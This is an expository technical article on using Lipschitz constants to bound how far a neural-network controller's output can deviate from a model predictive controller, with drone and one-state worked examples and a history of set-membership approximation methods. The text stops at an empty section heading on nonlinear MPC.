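# Lipschitz bounds on the deviation of a learned controller from a baseline controller

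## Two controllers, their Lipschitz constants and the bound on their difference

A feedback controller, such as an autopilot or cruise control, reads the state of a system and returns a control input. Engineers usually derive a controller from a mathematical model of the system, and for many controllers they can prove that the system will stay within its safety limits. They also train neural networks to do the same job, either because a network computes its output faster than the original controller or because it performs better. A trained network normally comes without such a proof. One way to recover part of the proof is to bound how far the network's output can differ from the original controller's, then check that the system tolerates an error of that size. The bound uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

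A drone that moves only up and down makes a simple case. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, describe it by its altitude and its vertical speed, and these two numbers make up the state, x. The input, u, is the thrust in newtons. The plant, f, is the system under control, in the form of a rule that turns the present state and input into the next state. For a drone of 1 kg and time steps of 0.05 seconds, the rule is

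next altitude = altitude + 0.05 × speed

next speed = speed + 0.05 × (thrust − 9.81 − 0.0001 × speed³),

where 9.81 stands for gravity and the cubic term for air drag.

A policy is a function from states to inputs. The learned policy, π, is the controller produced by training, and the baseline controller, π₀, is one whose behaviour engineers already understand. In closed loop with the learned policy, the state of a plant with dynamics f evolves as x(k+1) = f(x(k), π(x(k))). The deviation at a state x is the size of π(x) − π₀(x), and a deviation bound, ε, is a number that the deviation does not exceed anywhere on a chosen set of states. On the drone, a deviation of 1 N changes the speed one step later by 0.05 m/s. Adding up such changes over time to find the tube of states the drone might reach is a separate calculation.

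The baseline is most often a model predictive controller (MPC). At each step it starts from the measured state, uses the plant model to predict the effect of candidate input sequences over a short horizon, and searches for the sequence that minimizes an objective function within the limits on states and inputs. It applies only the first input of that sequence, then repeats the search at the next measurement. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in detail. The drone's controller plans 30 steps ahead, or 1.5 seconds, and its objective penalizes squared deviations from an altitude of 25 m, zero speed and the 9.81 N of thrust that balances gravity. In the drone simulations, each search took 42 milliseconds on average and 214 at worst, although a new input was due every 50 milliseconds. The network that replaced the search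 needed about half a millisecond.

When π₀ is an MPC, it generally has no convenient formula. Solving the optimisation problem at a given state gives the value of π₀ there, but information about its shape between such states has to come from another source.

### Lipschitz constants, norms and units

A function π has Lipschitz constant L on a set of states if

‖π(x) − π(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states x and y in the set.

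The double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. Any number larger than a valid L is also valid, so overestimating L only makes the bound less precise, but underestimating it invalidates any result that relies on it.

A global Lipschitz constant holds on the whole state space, while a local one holds only on a stated set. The function x² has no global constant because its slope grows without bound, but it has the constant 2 on the interval from −1 to 1. Feed-forward networks with the usual activation functions always have a finite global constant. A nonlinear MPC need not have one, which is why Alsmeier and colleagues had to assume it in their 2025 paper; the 2026 paper on the drone needs only local constants. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) also replaces the global constant for the optimal cost of an MPC with a bound that scales with the size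 of the state and is therefore tighter near the target.

The value of L depends on the norm. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, allow any norm for the states and any other for the outputs, and observe that for an affine function, one of the form Ax + b, the constant is the matching norm of the matrix A. Take a hand-made baseline for the drone:

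thrust = 9.81 − 3 × (altitude − 25) − 4 × speed.

Its constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5 under the Euclidean norm, which measures straight-line distance. Under the maximum norm, which measures distance as the larger of the altitude difference and the speed difference, the constant is 3 + 4 = 7. If the distance is the sum of the two differences, the constant is 4.

None of these three constants is better in itself, because a bound multiplies the constant by a distance, and the distance also depends on the norm. For states within 3 m of the target altitude and 1 m/s of standstill, the thrust differs from its value at the target by at most 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 13 N. The Euclidean norm gives a bound of 5 × 3.16 = 15.8 N, the sum norm gives 4 × 4 = 16 N, and the maximum norm gives 7 × 3 = 21 N. If altitude is measured in units of 3 m instead, the gains become 9 and 4, all these states lie within distance 1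 of the target in the maximum norm, and the bound is 13 × 1 = 13 N, which is exact. A constant quoted without its norm and units is therefore hard to interpret, and a poor choice of units can by itself loosen a bound. Alsmeier and colleagues note in a footnote of the drone paper that their theory works in any of the standard norms, though the choice may affect how conservative the result is.

### The bound from one state

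Suppose the two controllers have constants L_π and L₀ on some set, and that someone has evaluated both at one state c in it. For any other state x in the set, add and subtract the values at c:

π(x) − π₀(x) = [π(x) − π(c)] + [π(c) − π₀(c)] + [π₀(c) − π₀(x)].

The triangle inequality states that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The first bracket is at most L_π‖x − c‖, the last is at most L₀‖x − c‖, and the middle one is the deviation at c. Hence

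deviation at x ≤ deviation at c + (L_π + L₀)‖x − c‖.

A natural choice for c is the target state, where both controllers should return nearly the same input. The bound grows linearly with distance from c, and in practice it grows quickly. For the drone, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the constants numerically and settled on 20 for the MPC and 25 for the network, using the Euclidean norm with metres and metres per second weighted equally. These constants sum to 45, so even if the controllers agree exactly at the target, the bound reaches 60 N at a distance of 1.33. The permitted thrust runs from −30 to 30 N, so two permitted inputs can differ by at most 60 N, and beyond that distance the bound adds no restriction to the thrust limits.

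The derivation compares every x with the same fixed c, so it does not need a full Lipschitz constant, which covers all pairs of states. A constant that bounds only changes from c is enough and may be smaller. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) derives such bounds around a nominal input for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero.

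### The bound from many samples

The remedy for a cone that opens too fast is to start many cones close together. Evaluate both controllers at sampled states x₁, …, x_N. The sample error, ε_D, is the largest deviation found among them. The covering radius, δ, is the largest distance from any state in the set to its nearest sample. Given any x, take its nearest sample as c. The deviation at c is at most ε_D and the distance is at most δ, so everywhere on the set

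ε = ε_D + (L_π + L₀)δ.

Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021) prove this inequality in an appendix to *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, as a step towards a probabilistic statement about randomly started demonstrations. Alsmeier and colleagues made it the central theorem of their 2025 paper and solved it for the radius. To guarantee a deviation of at most ε with this bound, a designer needs a sample within δ = (ε − ε_D)/(L_π + L₀) of every state. In the drone example, the tolerable deviation is 3 N and the sample error is about 2 N. This leaves 1 N for the gaps between samples and gives δ = 1/45 ≈ 0.022, so every state must have a sample within roughly 2 cm of altitude or 2 cm/s of speed.

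The sample error is a maximum, so an average cannot replace it. The 2025 paper trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum by applying a torque. The simpler of the two networks had an R² of 0.985 on held-out states (1 would be a perfect fit), but at its worst training state its torque differed from the MPC's by 3.23, about a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal.

The formula is also looser than it could be because it gives a single number for the whole set. It adds the largest sample error to a term for the widest gap, although the two may occur in different parts of the set. The proof by Al Makdah and colleagues includes a tighter intermediate bound, in which the deviation at x is at most the smallest value, over all samples, of the deviation at that sample plus (L_π + L₀) times its distance from x. This local bound can be much lower than ε where the fit is good.

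### Where a local constant applies

Local constants are worth using because they are often much smaller than global ones. If L satisfies the definition for every pair of states in a set, it applies to any x and c in that set. But L is usually obtained by bounding the slope of the function over the set, meaning the norm of its matrix of partial derivatives, rather than by checking pairs. Adding up the slope along the straight line from c to x shows that the output changes by at most the steepest slope on that segment times its length. This argument requires the whole segment to lie in the set, a condition that is easy to overlook, because the slope has not been bounded outside it.

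Bounding a controller's slope on two separate intervals does not bound how much its output changes from one interval to the other. Suppose the output is −5 for states from −1 to −0.1 and +5 for states from 0.1 to 1, with a linear ramp in between. The slope is zero on both outer intervals, but their outputs differ by 10 because the segment between them crosses the ramp, where the slope is 50.

This problem doesn't arise on convex sets, because they contain the segment between any two of their points. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, assume convexity when they state that the constant of a differentiable function equals its largest slope. Jordan and Dimakis extend the equality to functions with kinks, such as ReLU networks. They state it for open sets in general, but their proof also uses the segment between two points, so the set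 has to contain that segment.

For an MPC, the set where a local constant holds is seldom so convenient. The law is smooth as long as the same constraints stay active, for instance while the thrust stays at its upper limit, and the regions where this holds can have any shape. In the drone paper, Alsmeier and colleagues therefore require that the sample near x also lie in the same neighbourhood of regular behaviour as x. They state that covering the state space with samples does not ensure this, so their guarantee remains conditional on this requirement. How much the requirement matters depends on whether the law is continuous at the border between regions. If it is, the larger of the constants on the two sides covers a segment that crosses the border, but if the law jumps there, no constant does.

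### Why the samples and the two constants allow nothing better

The sampled-set bound looks crude, and one might hope that a cleverer proof would improve it. No proof can, as long as it uses only the sample error, the covering radius and the two constants. Let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest sample. This function is zero at every sample, reaches δ at the state farthest from all of them, and has Lipschitz constant 1. Now take a single input and suppose that

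π(x) = ε_D + L_π d(x) and π₀(x) = −L₀ d(x).

The two controllers have Lipschitz constants of exactly L_π and L₀, and they differ by ε_D at every sample. Between samples, one controller's output increases while the other's decreases, so at the state farthest from the samples they differ by ε_D + (L_π + L₀)δ, which equals the bound. Since this pair is consistent with all the available information, that information cannot guarantee a smaller bound.

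Knowing the sampled outputs of each controller, and not only their largest difference, can help somewhat. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, gives the tightest limits for that case. If a function with Lipschitz constant M takes the value y_k at x_k, then at x it lies between y_k − M‖x − x_k‖ and y_k + M‖x − x_k‖. The smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit over all samples form two envelopes. Each envelope is a function with constant M that passes through the data, so the unknown function could coincide with either. The midpoint between them minimises the worst-case error, which is at most M times the covering radius; the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the same reconstruction. For two controllers, the largest deviation consistent with the data is the gap between the upper envelope of one and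 the lower envelope of the other. Where neighbouring samples of a controller differ a lot, its envelopes lie close together and this gap is smaller than ε. At the edge of the set, where there are samples on one side only, there is often no gain.

### The Lipschitz constant of the difference

The worst case above needs two controllers that slope in opposite directions. A network trained to imitate the baseline will normally slope the same way, so adding the constants can overestimate the deviation. In an experiment by Al Makdah and colleagues with a simulated vehicle, the expert was a linear controller with constant 0.51. When they allowed the learned policy a constant of up to 1, it reproduced the expert exactly, so the deviation was zero at every state. The formula with the allowed constants still gives a bound of 1.51δ.

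A better quantity is the Lipschitz constant L_e of the difference e(x) = π(x) − π₀(x). Applying the definition to e directly gives

deviation at x ≤ deviation at c + L_e‖x − c‖, and ε = ε_D + L_e δ for a sampled set.

Luo and colleagues include the short proof that the constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their constants. Changing the sign of π₀ does not change its constant, so L_e ≤ L_π + L₀ and the new bounds are never worse. Because π = π₀ + e, the same rule gives L_π ≤ L₀ + L_e, and swapping the controllers gives L₀ ≤ L_π + L_e. Together these show that L_e is at least |L_π − L₀|. Al Makdah and colleagues also trained a policy with its constant capped at 0.1, and for that policy L_e is at least 0.41, however good the training.

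L_e can be large even when the deviation is small. If a network differs from its baseline by 0.01 sin(500x), the deviation never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but L_e is 5. L_e is small only when the slopes of the two controllers nearly match, and ordinary training penalises only errors in the values.

L_e is also harder to obtain, because both controllers must be analysed together. For ReLU networks that approximate an MPC, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) uses mixed-integer optimisation to compute the exact worst-case error and the exact local Lipschitz constant of the error. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) bounds the worst-case difference itself.

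### A worked example

Let the state x be a number between −1 and 1, the baseline π₀(x) = −2x, and the learned policy π(x) = −2.2 tanh x. The learned policy is in effect a network with one neuron, whose activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function whose values level off towards −1 and 1.

Both formulas are known, so the bound can be compared with the true deviation, e(x) = 2x − 2.2 tanh x. This is zero at x = 0, falls to −0.041 near x = 0.31, returns to zero near x = 0.55 and then grows to 2 − 2.2 × 0.7616 = 0.324 at x = 1. Negative states give the same values with the opposite sign, so the true maximum deviation is 0.324 in absolute value, at x = ±1.

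The baseline has slope −2 everywhere, so L₀ = 2. The learned policy has slope −2.2(1 − tanh² x), which is steepest at x = 0, so L_π = 2.2 and L₀ + L_π = 4.2. The slope of their difference is 2 − 2.2(1 − tanh² x), which ranges from −0.2 at x = 0 to 1.08 at x = ±1, so L_e = 1.08. The sampled version uses twenty samples at ±0.05, ±0.15, …, ±0.95, so every state is within δ = 0.05 of a sample. The largest deviation among the samples is ε_D = 0.272, at ±0.95.

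| Information used | Calculation | Bound on the deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at c = 0, with L_π + L₀ | 0 + 4.2 × 1 | 4.2 |
| Agreement at c = 0, with L_e | 0 + 1.08 × 1 | 1.08 |
| Twenty samples, with L_π + L₀ | 0.272 + 4.2 × 0.05 | 0.482 |
| Twenty samples, with L_e | 0.272 + 1.08 × 0.05 | 0.326 |
| Both formulas | evaluated at x = ±1 | 0.324 (true value) |

The bound of 4.2 is looser than one obtained from the output limits alone. On this set the baseline's output never exceeds 2 in magnitude and the learned policy's never exceeds 1.68, so the two can differ by at most 3.68, even with opposite signs. Using L_e reduces the one-point bound to about a quarter of 4.2, which is still more than three times the actual maximum difference.

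Twenty samples help far more, but with the summed constants the bound cannot go below 0.482, even using all forty sampled outputs. The samples do not rule out that, after the last one at x = 0.95, the learned policy climbs with slope 2.2 while the baseline keeps falling with slope −2. That would add 4.2 × 0.05 = 0.21 to the deviation by x = 1. The tanh does not do this, but ruling it out requires more information than the samples and the two constants. L_e is one way to provide that information, and it brings the bound within 0.002 of the true maximum.

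Using L_e instead of the sum of the constants also reduces the number of samples needed. Keeping the term for the gaps below 0.01 on this interval takes 420 evenly spaced samples with the sum and 108 with L_e, a ratio of about 3.9. The ratio grows with the number of states, because the spacing must shrink by the same factor along every dimension. For a system with four states and the same values of the sum and L_e, using the sum would take roughly 230 times as many samples.

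## 1995 to 2010: Enclosing a predictive controller from finitely many samples

In the 1990s, predictive control suited mainly slow processes, because a computer had to finish an optimisation between one measurement and the next. For faster plants, engineers looked for ways to optimise at the design stage, so that the controller only had to evaluate a stored law quickly during operation. When the plant and its constraints are linear and the objective is quadratic, they can store the exact law, which is affine on each of a set of regions of the state space. But the number of regions grows fast with the number of states and the length of the horizon, and a nonlinear predictive controller generally has no such formula. In these cases engineers had to approximate the law and ask how far the approximate inputs could be from the exact ones.

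### A neural network in place of the optimiser

In *A Receding-Horizon Regulator for Nonlinear Systems and a Neural Approximation* (1995), Parisini and Zoppoli replaced the MPC optimiser with a feedforward neural network. They set out the theory again in a chapter of *Neural Systems for Control* (Omidvar and Elliott, 1997). If the applied input differs from the optimal one by less than a certain tolerance at every step, the state stays in an invariant set (one the system never leaves once inside) and eventually enters and remains in any chosen neighbourhood of the target. If the MPC law is continuous, then for every ε > 0 some network with one hidden layer deviates from it by less than ε everywhere on the set, so a network exists that keeps the system stable.

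Parisini and Zoppoli wrote that they could not yet compute the tolerance, and they called the required number of hidden units an open problem. *Nonlinear Stabilization by Receding-Horizon Neural Regulators* (Parisini and colleagues, 1998) later added algorithms for choosing that number. Even if a good network exists, training may not find it. Training minimised the squared error integrated over all states, which does not limit the largest deviation. Their result on how fast the error falls as units are added does not limit the largest deviation either.

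The chapter mentions a simpler design that stores the MPC's inputs on a grid of states and returns the input stored at the nearest grid point. Zoppoli and Parisini rejected it because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Ten years after the first paper, a group at the Politecnico di Torino went back to stored inputs, which yield an error bound.

### What the samples imply about the exact law

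*FMPC* (Canale and Milanese, 2005) introduced the method for MPC laws made of affine pieces. *Set Membership approximation theory for fast implementation of Model Predictive Control laws* (Canale, Fagiano and Milanese, 2009) extended it to laws without that structure and added a stability proof. "Set membership" refers to treating the exact law π₀ as an unknown member of the set of all functions that fit the available information. That information consists of the inputs u₁, …, u_N that the MPC returns at the sampled states x₁, …, x_N, the Lipschitz constant L₀, and the limits on the input.

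With a single input, π₀(x) must lie between the two envelopes described in the previous section, here with the constant L₀:

upper(x) = min over k of (u_k + L₀‖x − x_k‖)

lower(x) = max over k of (u_k − L₀‖x − x_k‖).

Wherever an envelope passes the physical limits of the input, the limit replaces it. With several inputs, the construction applies to each one separately.

For the drone, suppose L₀ = 20 and there are two invented samples at the target altitude, with a thrust of 9.8 N at standstill and 8.3 N at a climbing speed of 0.1 m/s. The midpoint is 0.05 from each sample, so the thrust there can differ from each sampled value by at most 1 N. The first sample puts it between 8.8 and 10.8 N and the second between 7.3 and 9.3 N. The exact MPC must therefore return between 8.8 and 9.3 N, an interval of 0.5 N compared with 2 N from either sample alone.

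All of this depends on L₀, which the group usually estimated from the same samples. A continuous law on a closed and bounded set can fail to have a finite Lipschitz constant, although the group argued that it always has one. For example, the square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without bound near 0. A continuous law made of finitely many affine pieces does have a finite constant, which is the largest gain of any piece. For other MPC laws, a finite L₀ is an extra assumption.

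### The midpoint and the nearest point

A fast controller has to return one number from the interval. If it returns v, the exact input could be as high as upper(x) or as low as lower(x), so the worst error is the larger of upper(x) − v and v − lower(x). These add up to the interval's width, so the larger is at least half the width, and it equals half only when v is the midpoint. The midpoint therefore minimizes the worst error at every state, so it also minimizes the guaranteed average error.

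In the drone example, the midpoint is 9.05 N and its error is at most 0.25 N. The nearest-point rule returns the stored input of the closest sample, here either 9.8 or 8.3 N, and may be wrong by 1 N. In general, its error is at most L₀ times the distance to that sample, or at most L₀δ over the whole set. The midpoint's error is also at most L₀δ, but its bound is smaller wherever neighbouring samples narrow the interval.

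The nearest-point rule is fast on a regular grid because the computer finds the closest sample by rounding each component of the state. This takes the same time however many samples there are, whereas a plain evaluation of the midpoint goes through all N of them. The nearest-point rule also satisfies the input limits automatically, since it only returns inputs that the MPC has produced.

The rule with the smallest guaranteed error is not always the most accurate in practice. Canale, Fagiano and colleagues (2010), in *Set Membership approximations of predictive control laws*, compared the midpoint and nearest-point rules with linear interpolation between samples on a nonlinear system with two states. With 2,500 samples, the simulated trajectories differed from those of the exact MPC by an average of 7.8% for the midpoint, 8.6% for the nearest point and 1.6% for interpolation. The midpoint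 minimizes the error for the worst-case law that fits the data, but the real law was smoother than that. Interpolation also brought the state to the target, whereas the other two rules left it slightly away from the target.

### From an input error to a trajectory error

The 2009 stability result concerns linear plants, whose next state is Ax + Bu. If the approximate input is wrong by at most ε, the error displaces the next state by at most μ = ‖B‖ε. Canale and colleagues combined two bounds to follow this displacement over time.

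The closed loop with the exact MPC has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_F = ‖A‖ + L₀‖B‖. Each step can therefore multiply the distance between the exact and the approximate trajectory by L_F and add another μ. After t steps the distance is at most

μ(1 + L_F + L_F² + … + L_F^(t−1)).

If L_F exceeds 1, this sum grows exponentially. The other bound relies on the exact MPC steering the state to the target. Canale and colleagues build a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that shrinks at every step under the exact law. Under the approximate law, it shrinks until the state is within a small distance of the target, and that distance is proportional to μ. Both trajectories therefore end up near the target, and so near each other. At each moment, the distance between the trajectories is at most the smaller of the two bounds, so it never exceeds Δ, the largest value of that smaller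 bound over all time.

Δ tends to zero as the samples become denser. The proof requires that the exact MPC stabilises the plant and that the sampled region is large enough to contain every trajectory with a margin of Δ. It guarantees that the state limits hold after a finite number of steps, but not from the start.

Their first example was a double integrator, a mass pushed along a frictionless line. The state is its position and speed, both limited to between −1 and 1 after the first step, and the input lies between −1 and 1. They found L₀ = 1.4 and L_F = 3.19. With 1.6 million samples, μ is 0.0014, but the exponential bound reaches 0.67 after six steps and 2.1 after seven. Solving the optimisation online took 25 milliseconds on average.

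| Samples and rule | Guaranteed input error | Guaranteed trajectory distance, Δ | Largest distance in simulations | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, midpoint | 0.052 | 3.2 | 0.09 | 0.38 ms |
| 1,000, nearest point | 0.10 | 5.4 | 0.13 | 0.026 ms |
| 5,000, midpoint | 0.027 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 0.78 ms |
| 5,000, nearest point | 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.065 | 0.045 ms |
| 1.6 million, midpoint | 0.0013 | 0.85 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 540 ms |
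| 1.6 million, nearest point | 0.0026 | 1.3 | 0.0034 | 0.035 ms |

The approximations worked well with a thousand samples, but the guaranteed bound Δ on the trajectory distance was 3.2, which is too loose to be useful when position and speed may not exceed 1. Only the midpoint rule with 1.6 million samples brought Δ below 1, and it was then about twenty times slower than the optimisation it was meant to replace. The nearest-point rule stayed fast, but its Δ was 1.3.

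The bound was looser in a second example, which had two inputs and a nonlinear constraint. Canale and colleagues obtained Δ = 15 from 430,000 samples, for a plant whose states may not exceed 2. The distance stayed below 0.007 in the run they plotted. Most of this gap comes from converting input errors into trajectory distances, a step that multiplies worst-case bounds together.

### A car with an 8-bit processor

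Canale, Fagiano and Razza (2010) tried the nearest-point rule on a problem where the MPC really was too slow, in *Approximate NMPC for vehicle stability*. An active differential on the rear axle can turn a car slightly by sending different torques to the two wheels. The controller sets the differential's current, between −1 and 1 ampere, every 10 milliseconds. The exact MPC took about 30 milliseconds on a desktop computer and about 15 seconds on the cheap 8-bit processor chosen for the test.

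The MPC's input depended on six numbers: the error in the car's rate of turn, the sideslip angle, the steering angle, the speed and the last two inputs. The group computed the exact input at about 2.2 million combinations of these, using a finer grid for small errors in the rate of turn, and stored the results in 2.2 megabytes. On the 8-bit processor, looking up an input took at most 3 milliseconds, including communication with the computer that simulated the car. In a sharp steering reversal at 100 km/h, the car's rate of turn was almost the same as under the exact MPC, though there were small oscillations and some chattering of the current.

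The study supports the method's speed and typical accuracy, but gives no numerical error bound for this controller. Such a bound would probably have been hard to get with this grid. Even in the finer part, stored speeds are 2.77 m/s apart, and the distance δ to the nearest stored combination can reach about 1.4 if the six numbers are combined without rescaling. Since the current can never be wrong by more than 2 amperes, the bound L₀δ is then useful only if L₀ is below about 1.4. But the errors in the rate of turn on this grid span only 0.06 radians per second. If the current changes by just 0.1 ampere over that span, L₀ is at least about 1.7. Rescaling the variables would help, for the reason given earlier with the drone's units.

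Canale and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to determine in advance how many samples were needed, and recommended adding more until the performance was good enough. Zoppoli and Parisini's objection to grids also remained valid. In 2010 the group put the practical limit at seven or eight states in one paper and eight to ten variables in another.

### Bounds for a network that already exists

The same envelopes can check a controller built by other means. Canale, Fagiano and Milanese (2008), in *On the use of approximated predictive control laws for nonlinear systems*, considered any approximate controller with a Lipschitz constant, including a neural network. They drew the envelopes around the sampled errors instead of the sampled inputs, with L_π + L₀ as the constant. This gives the tighter, local form of the previous section's sampled-set bound, thirteen years before Al Makdah and colleagues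 published their proof.

Canale, Fagiano and Milanese (2010), in *Efficient model predictive control for nonlinear systems via function approximation techniques*, applied the bound to two small networks. Both were trained on 10,000 exact inputs to imitate an MPC for a nonlinear oscillator, with inputs between −5 and 5. For a network with three hidden units, the guaranteed maximum error was 1.7, and the largest error at 10,000 random states was 1.5. With ten hidden units, these values were 0.20 and 0.046. The bounds are useful and far tighter than the trajectory bounds above, though they rest on estimated constants. For the larger network, the group directly estimated the Lipschitz constant of the error as 1.9, less than half the network's own constant of 4.1.

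They also used the envelopes to correct the networks, by adding the midpoint of the error envelopes to each network's output. With 1,000 samples, this lowered the guaranteed error from 1.7 to 0.54 for the small network and from 0.20 to 0.15 for the larger one. Evaluation time rose from 0.03 to 0.11 milliseconds, while the optimisation took 100 milliseconds on average.

### A bound at the current state needs only L₀

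These bounds cover a whole set of states before the controller runs. Once it is running, the computer has one measured state x in front of it and has just calculated π(x). It does not know π₀(x), but it knows that π₀(x) lies between the envelopes. Hence

deviation at x ≤ the larger of upper(x) − π(x) and π(x) − lower(x).

The formula contains L₀ and samples of the baseline, but neither L_π nor any other evaluation of the network. If there is time to consult only the nearest sample c, the triangle inequality gives

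deviation at x ≤ ‖π(x) − π₀(c)‖ + L₀‖x − c‖,

which also holds for several inputs at once. This is never worse than the earlier bound from one state, because ‖π(x) − π₀(c)‖ is at most the deviation at c plus L_π‖x − c‖. The earlier formula assumes the steepest change the network could make between c and x, while this one uses the change it did make.

Suppose the drone's network returns 9.6 N at the state halfway between the two samples, where the MPC's thrust lies between 8.8 and 9.3 N. The deviation is then between 0.3 and 0.8 N. If the network is 0.2 N off at one of the samples and L_π is 25, the earlier formula gives an upper bound of 0.2 + 45 × 0.05 = 2.45 N for the same state.

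A computer can evaluate this bound at every step and apply the input stored for the nearest sample c whenever the bound exceeds the tolerable deviation. This fallback input has an error of at most L₀‖x − c‖, so it meets the tolerance if the samples are dense enough. If the true state is within r of the measured one, the applied input differs from the baseline's input at the true state by at most the bound plus L₀r, which still does not depend on L_π.

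The controller can also include this check, with the computer replacing any output that lies outside the envelopes with the value of the nearer envelope. This can only reduce the deviation from the MPC, which is then at most 2L₀δ at every state, whatever L_π is. This bound is twice the one for the nearest-point rule, but an accurate network's output will usually be much closer to the MPC's than the nearest sample's is.

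Without such a modification, the run-time bound guarantees nothing about states the system has yet to reach. A guarantee for a whole region must also cover the states between the sampled ones, where the network's output could have a narrow spike. L_π limits the height of such a spike.

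## 2002 to 2026: Finding the Lipschitz constant of the baseline controller

The run-time check relies on L₀, the Lipschitz constant of the baseline controller, which the Torino group usually estimated from its samples. Whether L₀ can be found more accurately depends on the baseline. A one-line calculation gives L₀ for linear feedback, but L₀ may not exist for a nonlinear MPC.

### Linear feedback

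If the baseline is u = Kx, then L₀ is the norm of the gain matrix K. For the hand-made drone controller, this was 5 in the Euclidean norm. In practice, the controller clips its output to the range the actuators allow. This cannot raise L₀, because clipping never moves two numbers further apart. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* uses the same fact to show that if a learned network stays within ε of an MPC that respects the input limits, its clipped output does too.

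Some limits apply to several inputs jointly, such as a cap on the total power of two motors. The controller can then apply the permitted input nearest to the one it computed. If the permitted inputs form a convex set, this never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs, though it can increase their distance in other norms.

### MPC with a linear model

With a linear model, linear constraints and a quadratic objective, the MPC solves a quadratic program at each step. Bemporad, Morari, Dua and Pistikopoulos showed in 2002 how to solve this program in advance for all states, which is called explicit MPC. The solution is the continuous, piecewise affine law described earlier, and its Lipschitz constant on a convex set is the largest gain of any piece. Each piece corresponds to one set of active constraints, which are the constraints that the optimal plan satisfies with equality.

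A plant with one state shows how the pieces arise. Let the next state be x + u, with x between −2 and 2, and let the MPC plan a single step. It minimizes (next state)² + 4u² while keeping the next state between −1 and 1. When x is between −1.25 and 1.25, the best input is u = −0.2x, which keeps the next state within its limits. Above 1.25, this input would push the next state above 1, so the MPC applies u = 1 − x instead. Below −1.25, it applies u = −1 − x for the same reason. The gain is 0.2 on the middle piece and 1 on the outer two, so L₀ = 1.

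The state limit makes the constant five times as large as the gain near the target. Something similar probably happens with the drone. Its cost weights imply a constant of about 7.8 near the target, while the estimate for the whole set is 20.

If there are limits on the inputs but none on the states, a formula gives an upper bound:

L₀ ≤ ‖H^(−1/2)‖ ‖H^(−1/2) G‖.

*Closed-loop Analysis of ADMM-based Suboptimal Linear Model Predictive Control* (2024) quotes the formula from earlier work. The objective is ½uᵀHu + uᵀGx plus terms without u, where u is the whole planned sequence. Without limits, the optimal sequence would be −H⁻¹Gx. With limits, it is the permitted sequence nearest to −H⁻¹Gx, in a distance weighted by H. Moving two points to their nearest points in a fixed convex set does not increase the distance between them. In the example, H = 10 and G = 2, so the formula gives 0.2. This would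 be correct without the state limit, but that limit makes the set of permitted inputs move as x changes, so the argument fails and the true constant is 1.

### Finding the largest gain without listing every piece

Once software has computed the explicit law, finding L₀ means taking the largest gain in a list. PPOPT's documentation page *Maximal Controller Gain* does this in one line of code for a double integrator with a ten-step horizon and gets 1.61. This becomes difficult when the list is long. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) bounds the number of different gains by the number of ways to choose at most as many active constraints as there are planned inputs. With 10 planned inputs and 60 constraints, that allows about 93 billion. Real laws usually have far fewer pieces. The law for a double integrator of roughly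 this size in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* has 317.

One way to avoid the list is to accept an overestimate of L₀. In *On the maximal controller gain in linear MPC*, Schulze Darup, Pannocchia and colleagues (2017) bound the largest gain from above without computing the explicit law. Schulze Darup continued this work with Dieter Teichrib. In a poster, they list the Lipschitz constant of a linear MPC law among the quantities their optimisation approach can compute, and their 2023 paper *Efficient Computation of Lipschitz Constants for MPC with Symmetries* covers laws with symmetries. Symmetry can shorten a search because mirrored pieces have equal gains, so in the one-state example it is enough to search the positive states.

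*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* finds the exact Lipschitz constant with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. One such variable per constraint records whether that constraint is active. For a given state, the program increases each state component by one unit in turn while holding the set of active constraints fixed. The resulting changes in the control input are the columns of the gain matrix for that piece of the controller. The solver searches over states and active sets for the largest gain.

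This was faster than listing the pieces on six of the seven test problems, the exception being the one with 27 pieces. For the largest law, with 729 pieces, it took about 8 seconds instead of 118. On another problem, the software that listed the pieces returned 11.98 when the exact value was 12.00, so a constant from a complete list can still be slightly too low.

The method works for the maximum norm and the sum norm, but not for the Euclidean norm. A Euclidean bound follows from the other two, because the Euclidean norm of a matrix is at most the square root of the product of its maximum and sum norms. For the law with 729 pieces, the constants 1.77 and 1.53 give a Euclidean constant of at most 1.65.

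Li and colleagues proved that no method can quickly compute the Lipschitz constant for every quadratic program, or even guarantee an approximation within 3%, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even for programs with only one state. The one-state proof turns a ReLU network into a quadratic program whose solution contains the network's output. A network with a single input can fold an interval repeatedly, doubling the number of linear pieces with each layer, and the slopes of these pieces can encode a hard logic problem. In their experiment, eight layers gave a program with one state, 32 constraints and 266 pieces.

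The problem is tractable if either the number of constraints or the number of planned inputs is fixed, so a short horizon helps more than a small number of states. The hard cases in the proof are artificial, since they do not come from a plant and a horizon. The test problems above took seconds to solve.

### The slope of a nonlinear MPC

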